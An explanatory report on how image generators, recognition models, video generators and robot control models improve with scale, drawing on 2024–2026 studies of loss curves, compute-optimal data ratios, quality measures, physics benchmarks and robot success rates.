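Here x is the compressed picture, ε is random noise and t is a noise level between 0 and 1. The model receives the mixture, the noise level and the caption, and predicts ε − x, the direction from the picture to the noise. The loss is the average squared error of that prediction, so it can't be compared with a language model's loss in nats.

Even a perfect model would make errors. When the noise level t is near 1, almost nothing of the picture remains, and the best prediction is an average of all the pictures that fit the caption. When t is near 0, the noise is too faint to make out. *Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Luma AI, found that its models were already close to the minimum possible error at both ends, and that most of the reducible loss lay at the noise levels in between.

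To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and uses its own predictions to turn the noise into an image, often in about 50 small steps. Developers usually add guidance, which means running the model with and without the prompt at each step and exaggerating the difference between the two predictions. Strong guidance makes pictures follow the prompt more closely but vary less.

### The first scaling studies

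Peebles and Xie trained 12 models on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and compared them using FID (Fréchet inception distance). FID measures how much the mean and spread of a recognition network's outputs differ between thousands of real and generated pictures, so lower is better. It improved steadily as the compute per pass through the model rose from 0.3 to 118.6 billion operations.

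Increasing compute without adding parameters also lowered FID considerably. This was done by halving the patch size, which quadruples the number of tokens but leaves the parameter count almost unchanged. Models of different sizes had similar FID when they used similar compute per pass. Extra sampling steps, however, did not make up for using a smaller model. With 1,000 steps, the second-largest model used five times as much compute per picture as the largest did with 128 steps, and still had a worse FID (25.9 against 23.7).

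Two years later Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters and 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The loss fell smoothly as model size and training time increased, with no sign of saturation. Models with lower loss also scored higher on tests of prompt-following and got more votes from human raters, so this loss is a more useful guide than the pixel loss Henighan and colleagues measured. But Esser and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so their study can't show how best to divide compute between model size and data.

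Liang and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Scaling laws for diffusion transformers* that model size should grow faster than the amount of data. According to Chickering and colleagues, the paper fitted its laws to runs below 10^19 FLOP and extended them to 10^21, more than 100 times as much compute.

### The controlled studies of 2026

Two larger studies contradict that advice. Chickering and colleagues trained six models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters on captioned 512×512-pixel web images. *Chimera* (Ge, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Adobe, covers 29 model sizes in 36 image training runs. Both teams tuned the learning rate on small models and used rules to transfer it to large ones, so that poor tuning at some sizes wouldn't distort the scaling curve.

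| Study | Training compute for the fit (FLOP) | Best model size grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | below 10^19 | C^0.57 |
| Chickering and colleagues | 10^19 to 10^22 | C^0.50 |
| Ge and colleagues | about 10^17 to 2 × 10^21 | C^0.48 to C^0.52 |

These small differences in the exponent matter more as compute grows. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.57 gives a model about 1.7 times larger than an exponent of 0.50 would, with correspondingly less training data.

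The best ratio of training data to parameters was higher for images than for text. Chickering and colleagues put it at about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the Chinchilla rule. The formula fitted by Ge and colleagues implies roughly 80 at their largest budget, counting only the parameters active for each token. They used smaller images and a different architecture, which may explain part of the gap. Chickering and colleagues found that the best ratio rose with resolution, from 165 at 256×256 pixels to 247 at 768×768.

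Higher resolution reduces the number of images a model needs. Each image supplies nine times as many tokens at 768×768 as at 256×256, so the optimal number of images per parameter falls by a factor of six. At 200 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would use about 18 billion images of 512×512 pixels. An estimate by Villalobos and colleagues implies that about 10 trillion images exist worldwide. Most of those are private, but image generators are still unlikely to run out of images soon, though good captions may be harder to find.

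Chickering and colleagues also find that training a model on twice the ideal amount of data, with the same compute, raises the loss by less than 0.5%. They conclude that this does very little harm, but in their fits ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 3%, so making up a 0.5% penalty would take nearly 50% more compute. Giving a model too little data was much more harmful, so they recommend choosing a smaller model when in doubt.

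One weakness of their study is that the largest model had been trained on its pictures nearly four times by the recommended stopping point. They cite evidence that repetition harms diffusion models less than language models. But if repeated pictures help less than new ones, the ideal ratio for fresh data could be different. Ge and colleagues avoided this problem by never training on the same data twice.

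### How much room is left?

Neither study found a flattening beyond what a power law predicts, but we can't tell from the six *Abra* models how close image generation is to its floor. The estimate depends almost entirely on whether the fit includes the smallest model, which Chickering and colleagues treated as an outlier:

| Fit | Floor | Exponent | Loss at 10^22 FLOP | Forecast at 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
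| With the smallest model | 0.387 | 0.037 | 0.597 | 0.549 |
| Without it | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.596 | 0.541 |

The two curves give almost the same forecast even after a thousandfold increase in compute. But about a third of the loss at 10^22 FLOP is reducible in the first fit, while nearly all of it is reducible in the second. The second fit's near-zero floor can't be correct, since no model can always work out exactly which noise was added to a picture. It probably reflects the same trade-off between floor and exponent that affects fits for text.

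Ge and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to many more model sizes and got an irreducible loss of 0.126. At their largest compute budget, the formula gives a total loss of about 0.138, so only about 9% of it is reducible. The reducible part falls as compute grows, with an exponent of about 0.16, close to the exponent for text. Ten times the compute would therefore remove nearly a third of the reducible part and lower the total loss by just under 3%.

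A small fall in total loss can still matter a good deal, as with the pixel models of Henighan and colleagues, because an obvious mistake like the wrong number of fingers on a hand may account for very little of the error. The loss curves show that scaling still works as expected, but not how much better the pictures will look.

Better methods can also help as much as a large increase in compute. Ge and colleagues report that their full design reached the same loss as a standard diffusion transformer with 7.3 times less compute. Training their final model took the equivalent of about 600 days on a single H100 chip, a twentieth of what the developers of Z-Image-Turbo reported. Ge and colleagues describe the two models as competitive on tests of how well images match their prompts. They made these comparisons themselves, and the results concern one model family.

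### What the quality measures miss

FID compares collections of pictures, so it is a poor measure of any single picture. A model could match the mean and spread of real photographs while often drawing three cats when prompted for four. FID is also sensitive to guidance. Peebles and Xie's best model had an FID of 9.62 without guidance and 2.27 with it. Chickering and colleagues found that larger models need less guidance, so testing every size at the same guidance setting can rank them wrongly.

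They chose the best guidance for each model and found that FID and several other measures followed power laws in compute. These included CLIPScore, which uses a recognition model to judge how well a picture matches its caption. But the best way to divide compute between model size and data depended on the measure. As compute grew, the best FID required more data per parameter, while the best CLIPScore required less. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem by relying on the diffusion loss during pretraining and using FID and similar tests only on the finished model. This gives a cleaner scaling law, but for a measure that customers don't directly care about.

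GenEval tests for specific errors by using an object detector to check whether a picture contains what a short prompt describes. Esser and colleagues published results by type of request. The first two columns below are for 512×512-pixel pictures, and the last is for the larger model after training on human preferences, at 1024×1024.

| Request | About 0.9 billion parameters | 8 billion | 8 billion, after preference training |
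|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Two objects | 72% | 84% | 94% |
| Number of objects | 52% | 66% | 72% |
| Colour | 78% | 74% | 89% |
| Position | 16% | 40% | 33% |
| Which object has which colour | 34% | 43% | 60% |

A model nine times larger was much better at counting and at placing objects, but a test of single objects alone would have suggested that scaling had stopped working. The last column shows that training on human preferences, together with the higher resolution, raised most of the scores but lowered the one for position. People evidently liked the pictures more even though objects were more often in the wrong place.

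These results are from 2024, and current models are better. Esser and colleagues also found that more detailed captions could reduce such errors without a larger model. In a smaller model, replacing half of the web captions with detailed ones written by a vision-language model raised the position score from 6.5% to 18% and the counting score from 33% to 42%. Web captions often don't mention where things are or how many there are, so a model trained on them has little chance to learn position or counting.

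Human votes can also flatten because a single overall preference can hide changes in specific abilities. Esser and colleagues asked raters separately which of two pictures looked better, which followed the prompt more closely and which spelled the requested words correctly. When they removed the largest of the three text encoders that interpret the prompt, the model still won 50% of the votes on looks against the full version, but only 46% on following the prompt and 38% on spelling. A single vote on which picture people liked could easily have missed the loss of spelling, especially if few prompts asked for text.

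Automated substitutes for human votes can also give higher scores to worse pictures. *Guidance Matters* (2026) tested HPSv2, a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer, and found that its scores kept rising with guidance even after the pictures had begun to deteriorate. When the researchers changed the colour saturation of 20 real photographs, the scores mostly rose with saturation. A developer who optimizes such a score may therefore mistake more vivid pictures for better ones.

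### Better image training or better language models?

Many people now make pictures through a general-purpose assistant. OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o in March 2025, and Google's Nano Banana models are part of its Gemini family. In older systems, a language model writes a prompt and passes it to a separate image generator. In built-in systems, the language model produces image tokens itself or passes its internal representations to an image decoder, so the picture can reflect the whole conversation and the model's knowledge. For example, the model can work out what belongs in a diagram of the water cycle before drawing it.

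A language model can improve pictures a good deal even when the image generator doesn't change. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-PE*, kept the image model Qwen-Image-2.1 fixed and varied only the language model that expanded users' short requests into detailed prompts. These are some of the results on Qwen's own benchmark:

| Prompt written by | Overall | Picture quality | Following the request | Creative generation |
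|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 54.4 | 55.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.1 | 55.6 | 62.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen-Image-PE, 9 billion parameters | 60.3 | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| Qwen-Image-PE, 397 billion parameters | 62.2 | 58.0 | 62.6 | 70.9 |

Without special training for the task, GPT-5.5 achieved nearly three quarters of the largest overall gain, but almost none of its gain was in picture quality. The trained rewriters improved quality somewhat more, probably because they had learned from descriptions of well-designed pictures and from feedback on the results. Scaling the rewriter from 9 billion to 397 billion parameters added about two points overall, so some of the gains from scale in image generation now come from scaling the language model.

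Rewriting the prompts improved lighting more than layout, which includes the arrangement of text and graphics. With the largest rewriter, the lighting score rose by about 12 points and the layout score by only 6. A better prompt can specify where a heading should go, but placing it correctly still depends on the image model.

OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored 64.7 on the same benchmark, ahead of every version of Qwen's system, while Nano Banana Pro scored 59.5. GPT Image 2's lead over the best Qwen version was largest in creative generation and less than one point in picture quality. A stronger language model could explain that pattern, but so could better image data, and the developers haven't published the experiments that would separate the two. A proper test would scale image training with the language model fixed, then scale the language model with image training fixed. Public studies of joint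 training disagree about whether text helps image generation, so they don't settle the question either.

### Models that recognize images

Recognition models turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, that other software can use to name objects or find their outlines. Researchers often test the features by linear probing, which means training a simple classifier on them while keeping the model fixed.

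Image models are often trained to match pictures to their captions, as OpenAI's CLIP was. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues trained models of this type on up to 2 billion public image-text pairs and found that errors fell as a power law in compute (*Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, 2023). Models trained on OpenAI's private data improved faster with compute at classifying ImageNet photographs, while models trained on the public data improved faster at finding the picture that matches a caption. Slow improvement on one test may therefore reflect the choice of training data more than a limit of scaling.

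Researchers have also trained models on pictures alone. DINO models, for example, learn to give consistent features to different crops of the same picture. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained DINO models and CLIP models, which also learn from captions, on the same 2 billion web images. They then used each model as the visual part of a system that answers questions about pictures. The DINO models kept improving up to 7 billion parameters, the largest size tested, while the CLIP models gained little beyond about 3 billion.

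*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model of the same size on about 1.7 billion images and found a different limit. With longer training, the model kept improving at classifying whole pictures, but its features for individual patches got worse, which hurt tasks such as outlining objects. The researchers fixed this by adding a term to the loss that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model. Without that term, longer training would have looked saturated on tasks such as outlining objects, even though it still improved classification.

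Image generators also learn to recognize objects. Chickering and colleagues applied linear probes to their diffusion models and found that ImageNet accuracy rose predictably with compute. At the budgets they tested, recognition needed less data per parameter than generation, but the amount it needed grew faster with compute. They estimate that the two amounts would be equal at about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, five times their largest budget.

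However, a larger recognition model isn't always the best use of compute. In *When Do We Not Need Larger Vision Models?*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran smaller pretrained models on the same picture at several resolutions and combined the features. These models often matched or beat larger ones at classification, outlining objects and judging depth, though the larger models still generalized better on rare and ambiguous examples. Like the smaller patches that Peebles and Xie used, the method replaces some of the extra parameters with more computation on each picture. Doubling a picture's width and height, for example, quadruples the number of patches to process.

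## Are video models still improving with scale?

Video models are still improving with scale. In controlled studies, larger models reach a lower loss, make more realistic clips and keep a scene coherent for longer. Scale has done less to make events in a clip follow correctly from earlier ones, and a model with a lower loss can be worse at this. The public evidence is more limited than for images, because the controlled studies cover small models or a single kind of video.

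### From a clip to tokens and back

Many video generators are diffusion transformers, like the image models described above, but they also have to handle time. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the report on its first Sora model, describes a network that compresses video in time as well as space, so each token covers a short stretch of the clip. Training and generation otherwise work much as they do for images.

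*Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used clips of 81 frames at 256×256 pixels, which last about three seconds and contain 16 million colour values. The compressor keeps the first frame separate and merges each group of four later frames into one, leaving 21 compressed frames with about 344,000 values in total. Each compressed frame becomes 256 tokens, so the clip has 21 times as many tokens as a single picture. If the model compares every token with every other, it makes about 440 times as many comparisons as it would for a single picture.

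The frames also have to be consistent with each other. If a ball rolls behind a sofa, it must have the same colour and a plausible speed when it comes out the other side, so the model has to keep track of things that are out of view. Some models generate all the frames together, while autoregressive models generate a few at a time and continue from their own output, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

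The loss is a poor measure of this kind of consistency. A model can predict most of a frame by copying the previous one, and a serious mistake in the small part that changes may hardly affect the average loss.

### Early evidence that scale helps

OpenAI's Sora report showed clips made from the same prompts at three stages of training, with 1, 4 and 32 times a base amount of compute. The clips improved markedly with more compute, but OpenAI chose the examples and published no loss curve or model size, so the comparison doesn't show how fast the gains shrink. Later in 2024, Meta presented Movie Gen, a model with 30 billion parameters, compared with about 700 million in early video diffusion transformers. Meta trained it on 6,144 H100 chips. Movie Gen showed how much developers were willing to invest, but a single model can't show how much quality improves with more compute.

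Those figures for Movie Gen come from Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, who measured the return on a much smaller scale. They trained models of up to 260 million parameters on low-resolution clips and fitted a formula like Chinchilla's:

L(N, T) = 0.486 + (N_c/N)^0.319 + (T_c/T)^0.292

N is the number of parameters, T is the number of training tokens, and N_c and T_c are fitted constants. Combining the two exponents as for Chinchilla gives a compute exponent of about 0.15, almost the same as for text. The best model size grew with compute C as C^0.41, so with ten times the compute, the best model had about 2.6 times the parameters and was trained on about 3.8 times the tokens.

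Yin and colleagues used at most 6 × 10^18 FLOP to find the best model size, then trained a model with nearly 100 times as much compute. Its loss was within 0.15% of their prediction. They also found that video models are unusually sensitive to the learning rate and batch size. If they had used the same poorly chosen settings for every run, their scaling law would have led to a model about two thirds larger than necessary at 10^22 FLOP. Porian and colleagues found a similar problem with poorly tuned text models.

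### A larger test on driving videos

A more recent study, *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (Besnier, Cao and colleagues, 2026), extends the evidence to 9 billion parameters. The researchers trained video models from scratch on footage from car cameras in 28 countries. Across more than 200 runs at 11 model sizes, from 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters, the loss fell as a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.154 and a floor of 0.052. They saw no sign of saturation up to the largest of these models.

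They then used the law to forecast that a 9-billion-parameter model would reach a loss of 0.0753. It reached 0.0781, which they describe as an error of only 3.6%. That percentage makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because most of the loss is a floor that scaling can't reduce. The 1.1-billion-parameter model had reached 0.0828, so the forecast implied an improvement of 0.0075. The larger model achieved about 60% of that, even with slightly more training than planned.

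Besnier and colleagues think the shortfall probably arose because they had to lower the learning rate partway through training to keep it stable. That is plausible, but the curve could also have been starting to flatten. They trained no models between 1.1 and 9 billion parameters, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

They also measured the quality of the clips with the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares whole clips the way FID compares pictures. The table gives FVD computed with two recognition networks. Lower is better in every column.

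| Parameters | Loss | FID | FVD (I3D) | FVD (VideoMAE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.115 | 26.9 | 176 | 198 |
| 135 million | 0.097 | 10.7 | 68 | 117 |
| 447 million | 0.089 | 8.7 | 48 | 99 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.083 | 5.6 | 34 | 89 |
| 9 billion | 0.078 | 4.9 | 37 | 76 |

Quality improves with every increase in size up to 1.1 billion parameters. At the last increase in size, one version of FVD improves and the other worsens, so the benefit of the largest model depends partly on which network is used to compute FVD.

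The study also gives some reason to think that video models can get by with less data than text models because they tolerate more repetition. Besnier and colleagues cut the footage for their 135-million-parameter model from 5,500 hours to 55 while keeping the total amount of training the same, so the model trained on each clip nearly 200 times. Its loss rose from 0.0939 to 0.0980. They call up to about 200 repeats harmless, but this increase is about 70% of the reduction they got by doubling the size of that model. The loss rose sharply only with 5.5 hours of footage and about 2,000 repeats. For text, the gains from repetition shrink quickly after about 16 passes. A diffusion model may tolerate more because each clip has different noise added every time.

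### A lower loss with worse results

Guo and colleagues designed a task in which a program can check whether a video is correct. Each clip shows a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube that starts solved and goes through nine prescribed turns. The first frame and the list of turns determine every later frame. The camera shows only three of the six faces, so stickers go out of view and later reappear elsewhere. The researchers trained models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 8 million clips, using each clip once. They counted the frame after a turn as correct only if all 12 visible stickers had the right colour.

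The loss followed a rough power law, and within each model a lower loss usually went with more correct frames. Between models, a lower loss did not reliably mean more correct frames. After 1.5 million clips, the autoregressive model with 1 billion parameters had a lower loss than the one with 70 million, but it got 4% of frames right while the smaller model got 41%. With about 9 × 10^18 FLOP each, the smaller model scored 45% and the larger one 0.3%. The larger model needed about 30 times that compute to reach 84%, the best score any model had at the end of its curve.

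The models learned to draw a realistic cube long before they learned to place its colours correctly. One 270-million-parameter model, for example, drew a convincing cube early in training but needed 17 times as much compute to get the stickers right. People who judge video models by how clips look may therefore think that progress has stopped while the models are still learning what should happen in the clips.

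More training on a model of fixed size soon stopped helping. A model with 120 million parameters improved only from 48% to 49% between 5 million and 8 million clips. Larger models went further, but nobody can say how far from these data. Guo and colleagues fitted power laws to two parts of the curve that joins the best results at each budget:

| Target, for autoregressive models | Forecast from the middle third | Forecast from the final third |
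|---|---|---|
| 98% of frames correct | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 98% of clips correct throughout | 10^34 FLOP | 2 × 10^22 FLOP |

The optimistic forecast for frames is about eight times the number used in the paper's largest run, while the pessimistic one is more than 100,000 times that number. These forecasts are meant as illustrations, and it would be unwise to use them for anything else.

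Predicting the cube's colours does not require a large model. A network with 2.8 million parameters that predicted them directly, without drawing anything, got the final state right in more than 99% of tests after 20 turns. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a 20-million-parameter video model to predict the sticker colours as well and to use those predictions when drawing. Its share of correct frames rose from 31% to 67%, matching a 550-million-parameter video model that had used 30 times the compute. A better training signal can therefore replace a lot of scale, but this one works only for cubes, and nobody has an equivalent list of everything that matters in ordinary video.

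### Can video teach a model the laws of physics?

OpenAI called scaling video models a promising path towards simulators of the physical world. Kang, Yue and colleagues tested this idea in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), using a simulator of simple two-dimensional shapes that move and collide according to classical mechanics. The simulator could produce unlimited training video, so they could scale both the data and the model. They tested the models on situations like those in training, on new combinations of familiar elements, and on situations outside the range of the training data.

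The predictions were essentially perfect in familiar situations and improved measurably with scale on new combinations. They failed outside the training range, and scaling didn't fix this. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the closest training example instead of learning a general rule. Colour matters most in determining which example is closest, followed by size, speed and shape. If every blue object in training had been a ball, a model might turn a blue square into a ball.

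Other evidence suggests that video models do learn some physics. *The Power of Next-Frame Prediction for Learning Physical Laws*, a 2024 paper, trained models to predict frames in six simulated settings and found that simple classifiers and regressions could predict physical properties from the models' internal features much better than from reasonable baselines. The two results are compatible, because a model can represent speed or gravity accurately in situations it has seen and still make errors in new ones.

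More varied data might make this weakness matter less. A model trained on an enormous range of real video rarely has to generate a situation unlike any in its training data, and new combinations, where results improved with scale in Kang's tests, are probably more common. Models may therefore produce plausible physics in most clips without learning the underlying laws. This would be enough for many films but not for a simulator that has to predict a rare accident correctly.

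Tests on models trained with real video also show uneven progress. *Towards World Simulator* (Meng, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found that scaling up fixed some physical errors, especially ones about single objects, but not those that depend on how a process unfolds. Describing the expected outcome in the prompt helped in simpler cases but not with an egg breaking or a stone sinking. *Apple-π* (2026) found that current models handle one physical law at a time better than several in sequence, where each event starts from the position and speed that resulted from the previous one. The models also do worse on real scenes than on simulated ones.

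### Realistic or correct?

A generated video can look real and still be physically wrong. Physics-IQ, a test introduced by Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, compares generated clips with recordings of real experiments. It has 66 experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets, filmed from three angles. A model is given a description of an experiment and its opening frame or a short opening clip, then generates the next five seconds. The score reflects how closely the result matches the recording in its pixels and in where, when and how strongly things move. Because no experiment repeats exactly, the researchers filmed each one twice and used the difference between the takes to set the highest score a model could be expected to reach. They found that visual realism and physical understanding were largely unrelated.

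In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found that 69 of the 198 prompts in the Physics-IQ test were unclear and that 59 recordings contained movement unrelated to the experiment. After correcting these faults and adapting the prompts to each model, they retested six newer models. Wan 2.2 dropped from first place to third, behind Grok Imagine Video and HunyuanVideo 1.5. Sora 2 gained the most, largely because clearer prompts stopped it from moving the camera when the test required a fixed view. Part of its earlier low score was therefore due to not following filming instructions rather than to a poor grasp of physics.

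Such rankings can't show whether scale improves how well models handle physics, because the six models come from different companies, which used different data and methods. A commercial model can also change without notice. Rädsch and colleagues found that Sora 2 did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025. A cleaner test would run Physics-IQ on several sizes of one model, such as the versions of Wan 2.1 with 1.3 billion and 14 billion parameters.

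### Tasks that Veo 3 wasn't trained for

Video models have begun to do tasks that nobody trained them for specifically, as large language models already do. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a starting picture and an instruction, and looked for the answer in the eight-second clip it produced. They report that Veo 3 could outline objects, edit pictures and solve mazes, among other tasks. With ten attempts allowed, its success rate on small mazes was 78%, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced five months before Veo 3.

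Scale may explain the improvement from Veo 2 to Veo 3, but Google hasn't said how large either model is or how much compute it used. Better captions, different data or more post-training could have produced the same improvement. A language model also rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches Veo, and Wiedemer and colleagues accept that some solutions probably come from this rewriter rather than the video model. The change between the two models shows that video systems were improving quickly in 2025, but we can't infer from it how much another tenfold increase in compute would help.

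Such a large jump doesn't necessarily require an enormous increase in compute. In the cube experiments, the largest model went from getting almost no frames right to getting most of them right with 30 times the compute. If other visual tasks behave the same way, a model can go from failing at a task to doing it competently in one generation, even though its loss has fallen smoothly.

### Which failures shrink with scale?

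Larger video models produce clips that stay coherent for longer. Besnier and colleagues trained driving models on 2.5-second clips and had them continue a difficult scene for five seconds. Models with fewer than 20 million parameters soon lost track of objects, the 1.1-billion-parameter model broke down after about 2.5 seconds, and only the 9-billion-parameter model stayed coherent to the end. This is one scene, but it fits the cube results. In that test, the 20-million-parameter model had no correct frames after the ninth turn, while the 1-billion-parameter model, trained on the same 5 million clips, had 10%.

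Longer clips remain difficult because mistakes accumulate. When Guo and colleagues gave their largest model the true video up to the start of the ninth turn, its accuracy on that turn rose from 10% to 45%. Larger models stay accurate for longer, but they still build on their own errors. Sinha and colleagues found the same problem in language models that had to keep a running total.

Video models have also improved at object permanence, the ability to keep an object in existence while it is out of sight. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI attributes the first appearance of object permanence in Sora to more pretraining compute. But keeping a hidden object unchanged is easier than working out how it has changed. One autoregressive model got 35% of frames right when some faces of the cube were hidden, and 93% when Guo and colleagues showed it all six. The model could predict how visible stickers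 would move, but had much more trouble keeping track of hidden ones.

Video models have improved least reliably at depicting physical cause and effect. OpenAI admitted in 2024 that Sora got shattering glass wrong and that food didn't always change when someone ate it. Later models are better at many such scenes, but in controlled tests they still fail in similar ways when a process has several stages or a situation is unlike the training data. More compute helps with multi-stage processes, though nobody can yet estimate well how much is needed. For unfamiliar situations, the best available evidence suggests that developers need more varied data or a different training method.

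How well a video model follows user controls depends more on its design than on its size. Changing Guo's model from deep and narrow to shallow and wide, with the same training clips and about 95 million parameters in both cases, raised the share of requested turns it performed from 17% to 91%. Performing a turn is much easier than showing its result correctly. An earlier version made the correct ninth turn in 81% of clips but got all the visible stickers right in only 0.3%. Size made little difference in the driving study, where two models fine-tuned to follow a given route strayed from it by an average of 3.9 metres at 1.1 billion parameters and 3.8 metres at 9 billion.

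## Are robot models still improving with scale?

Robot models usually do better when developers give them more recordings or a larger backbone, but the gains are much less regular than for text, images or video. In one study, adding recordings from other robots lowered the success rate. In another, a model with a 32-billion-parameter backbone did worse in altered settings than one with a 2-billion-parameter backbone. The models still have a lot of room to improve. In early 2026, the best of four leading models failed more than 80% of the time on a broad set of real tasks.

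### From camera images to movements

*ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a VLA model with a typical design. Its backbone turns the camera images and the written instruction into a sequence of vectors. A smaller network, the action head, combines these vectors with the robot's current state, such as its joint positions, and produces a short list of movement commands called an action chunk. In one test, each chunk contains 16 commands, and the robot carries out eight of them before the model processes new images.

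The action head works much like the image generators described earlier, but it turns noise into movement commands, in four steps. It learns from demonstrations, which are examples of a task that people record by operating the robot remotely. The loss therefore measures how closely the model reproduces the recorded movements, which can differ a lot from how often the robot completes the task.

A fall in prediction error is weak evidence that a robot has become more useful. Yu and colleagues trained two policies (models that choose a robot's movements) to plug in a phone charger. On recordings not used in training, the policies' average prediction errors were almost identical, at 0.0095 and 0.0094. On the real robot, the first policy succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts and the second in 9 of 10. Much of each recording shows the arms moving through open space, where a small error is harmless, but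 success depends on the few moments when the plug meets the socket. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *The Curse of Precision* that errors in predicted actions did not reliably track success.

Developers can scale the amount of robot data, the size of the backbone, or the variety of places, objects and robots in the data. A thousand more demonstrations at the same table add data but little variety. Larger datasets usually contain more variety too, so it is often hard to tell whether the quantity or the variety of data improved the model.

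### More hours of recordings

Some of the best real-world evidence for scaling data comes from LingBot-VLA, a model from the company Robbyant. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) increased its pretraining data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours of recordings, made with nine types of two-armed robot. They tested the models on 25 tasks with three types of real robot. With more data, the robots succeeded in a larger share of attempts and completed more of each task on average. The trend was similar on all three robots, and the researchers saw no sign of saturation at 20,000 hours. They did not fit a formula to the results, so they give no forecast for the next tenfold increase in data.

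They also compared the finished model with three others on 100 tasks, using four types of robot. Each model trained on 130 demonstrations per task for each type of robot, then made 15 attempts at each task.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Average progress through a task |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA | 16.9% | 35.2% |
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 27.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 7.3% | 16.7% |
| WALL-OSS | 3.9% | 10.7% |

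More data still helped, which is unsurprising with success rates this low. Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, and these models are near the bottom of it. The result shows that 20,000 hours is not yet enough, but it can't show how quickly the gains will shrink once robots succeed more often.

Generalist AI, another robotics company, says it trained its GEN-0 models on 270,000 hours of recordings, more than 13 times as much, and that they were still improving predictably. But its scaling curves show the models' error in predicting recorded actions, not how often robots succeed at tasks.

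Video of people working with their hands is much easier to collect than robot recordings, but it contains no robot commands. NVIDIA's EgoScale study found that prediction error also falls steadily as the amount of human video grows. In *RynnVLA-Latent*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured success rather than prediction error. They collected 30,100 hours of video, about 40% of it showing people, 40% real robots and 20% simulated robots. A separate network compressed the change between two nearby frames into 608 numbers, which stood in for an action. The policy learned to predict these numbers from images and instructions, then learned a particular robot's commands from ordinary demonstrations.

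Zhao and colleagues pretrained models with backbones of 2 billion and 4 billion parameters on between 10% and 100% of this video. They tested the models on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with changes to conditions such as lighting and camera position. Both models did best with all the video. The smaller one improved with each increase in video, while the larger one got slightly worse between 10% and 30% before improving.

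The gain from more video may be very small, though. Zhao and colleagues also trained both models on only about 1,000 hours from four of their datasets. The smaller model scored 82.3% and the larger one 84.2%, compared with 82.9% and 84.7% when trained on all 30,100 hours. So 30 times as much video added only about half a percentage point. The 1,000 hours were not a random sample and may have been unusually useful, in which case the choice of recordings mattered more than their number. Zhao and colleagues say that their results don't establish a general scaling law, and that they didn't fully separate the effect of the amount of data from differences in how much the models trained.

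### Which recordings help?

Lin and colleagues (2024) studied variety directly in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, training policies for single tasks and testing them with new objects in new places. Sartor and Thompson (2024) report in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* that performance roughly followed a power law in the number of different objects and places seen in training, with exponents between 0.446 and 0.844. If the law describes the shortfall from a perfect score, ten times as many objects or places would remove 64% to 86% of that shortfall. Adding new settings helped far more than collecting more demonstrations in the same setting.

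However, training on a wider variety of robots can make a model worse. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on parts of Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot recordings, then added other sources one at a time. They fine-tuned each version on a few demonstrations and tested it on LIBERO, the unaltered version of the tabletop test, and on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. For LIBERO, they tried fine-tuning the whole model and fine-tuning it with the backbone fixed.

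| Pretraining data | LIBERO, backbone fixed | LIBERO, whole model trained | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot data | 66.9% | 81.9% | 45.1% |
| Open X-Embodiment | 77.3% | 86.4% | 54.7% |
| Plus other real robots | 73.8% | 84.0% | 48.8% |
| Plus simulated robots | 72.1% | 83.7% | 49.6% |
| Plus recordings of joint movements | 75.1% | 84.5% | 50.0% |

Every mixture beat training without robot data, but the smallest mixture was best in all three tests. On RoboCasa, adding data from the other real robots cancelled more than half the benefit of pretraining.

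The extra recordings may still have been useful. Wang and colleagues describe a main training stage of 200,000 steps with 256 examples each, or about 51 million examples, while their full mixture holds about 180 million. If every version trained for the same number of steps, each new source replaced some Open X-Embodiment data. A longer run might have benefited from both. The experiment is better evidence about how to divide a fixed amount of training among data sources than about what happens when developers increase data and compute together.

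They also tested the models on a real robot arm. The operators didn't know which model they were running, so they couldn't favour one by placing the objects more carefully. All the pretrained models did substantially better than the one without robot pretraining. Adding the simulated recordings lowered scores on three of the four tasks, but with only ten attempts per task, small differences could be due to chance.

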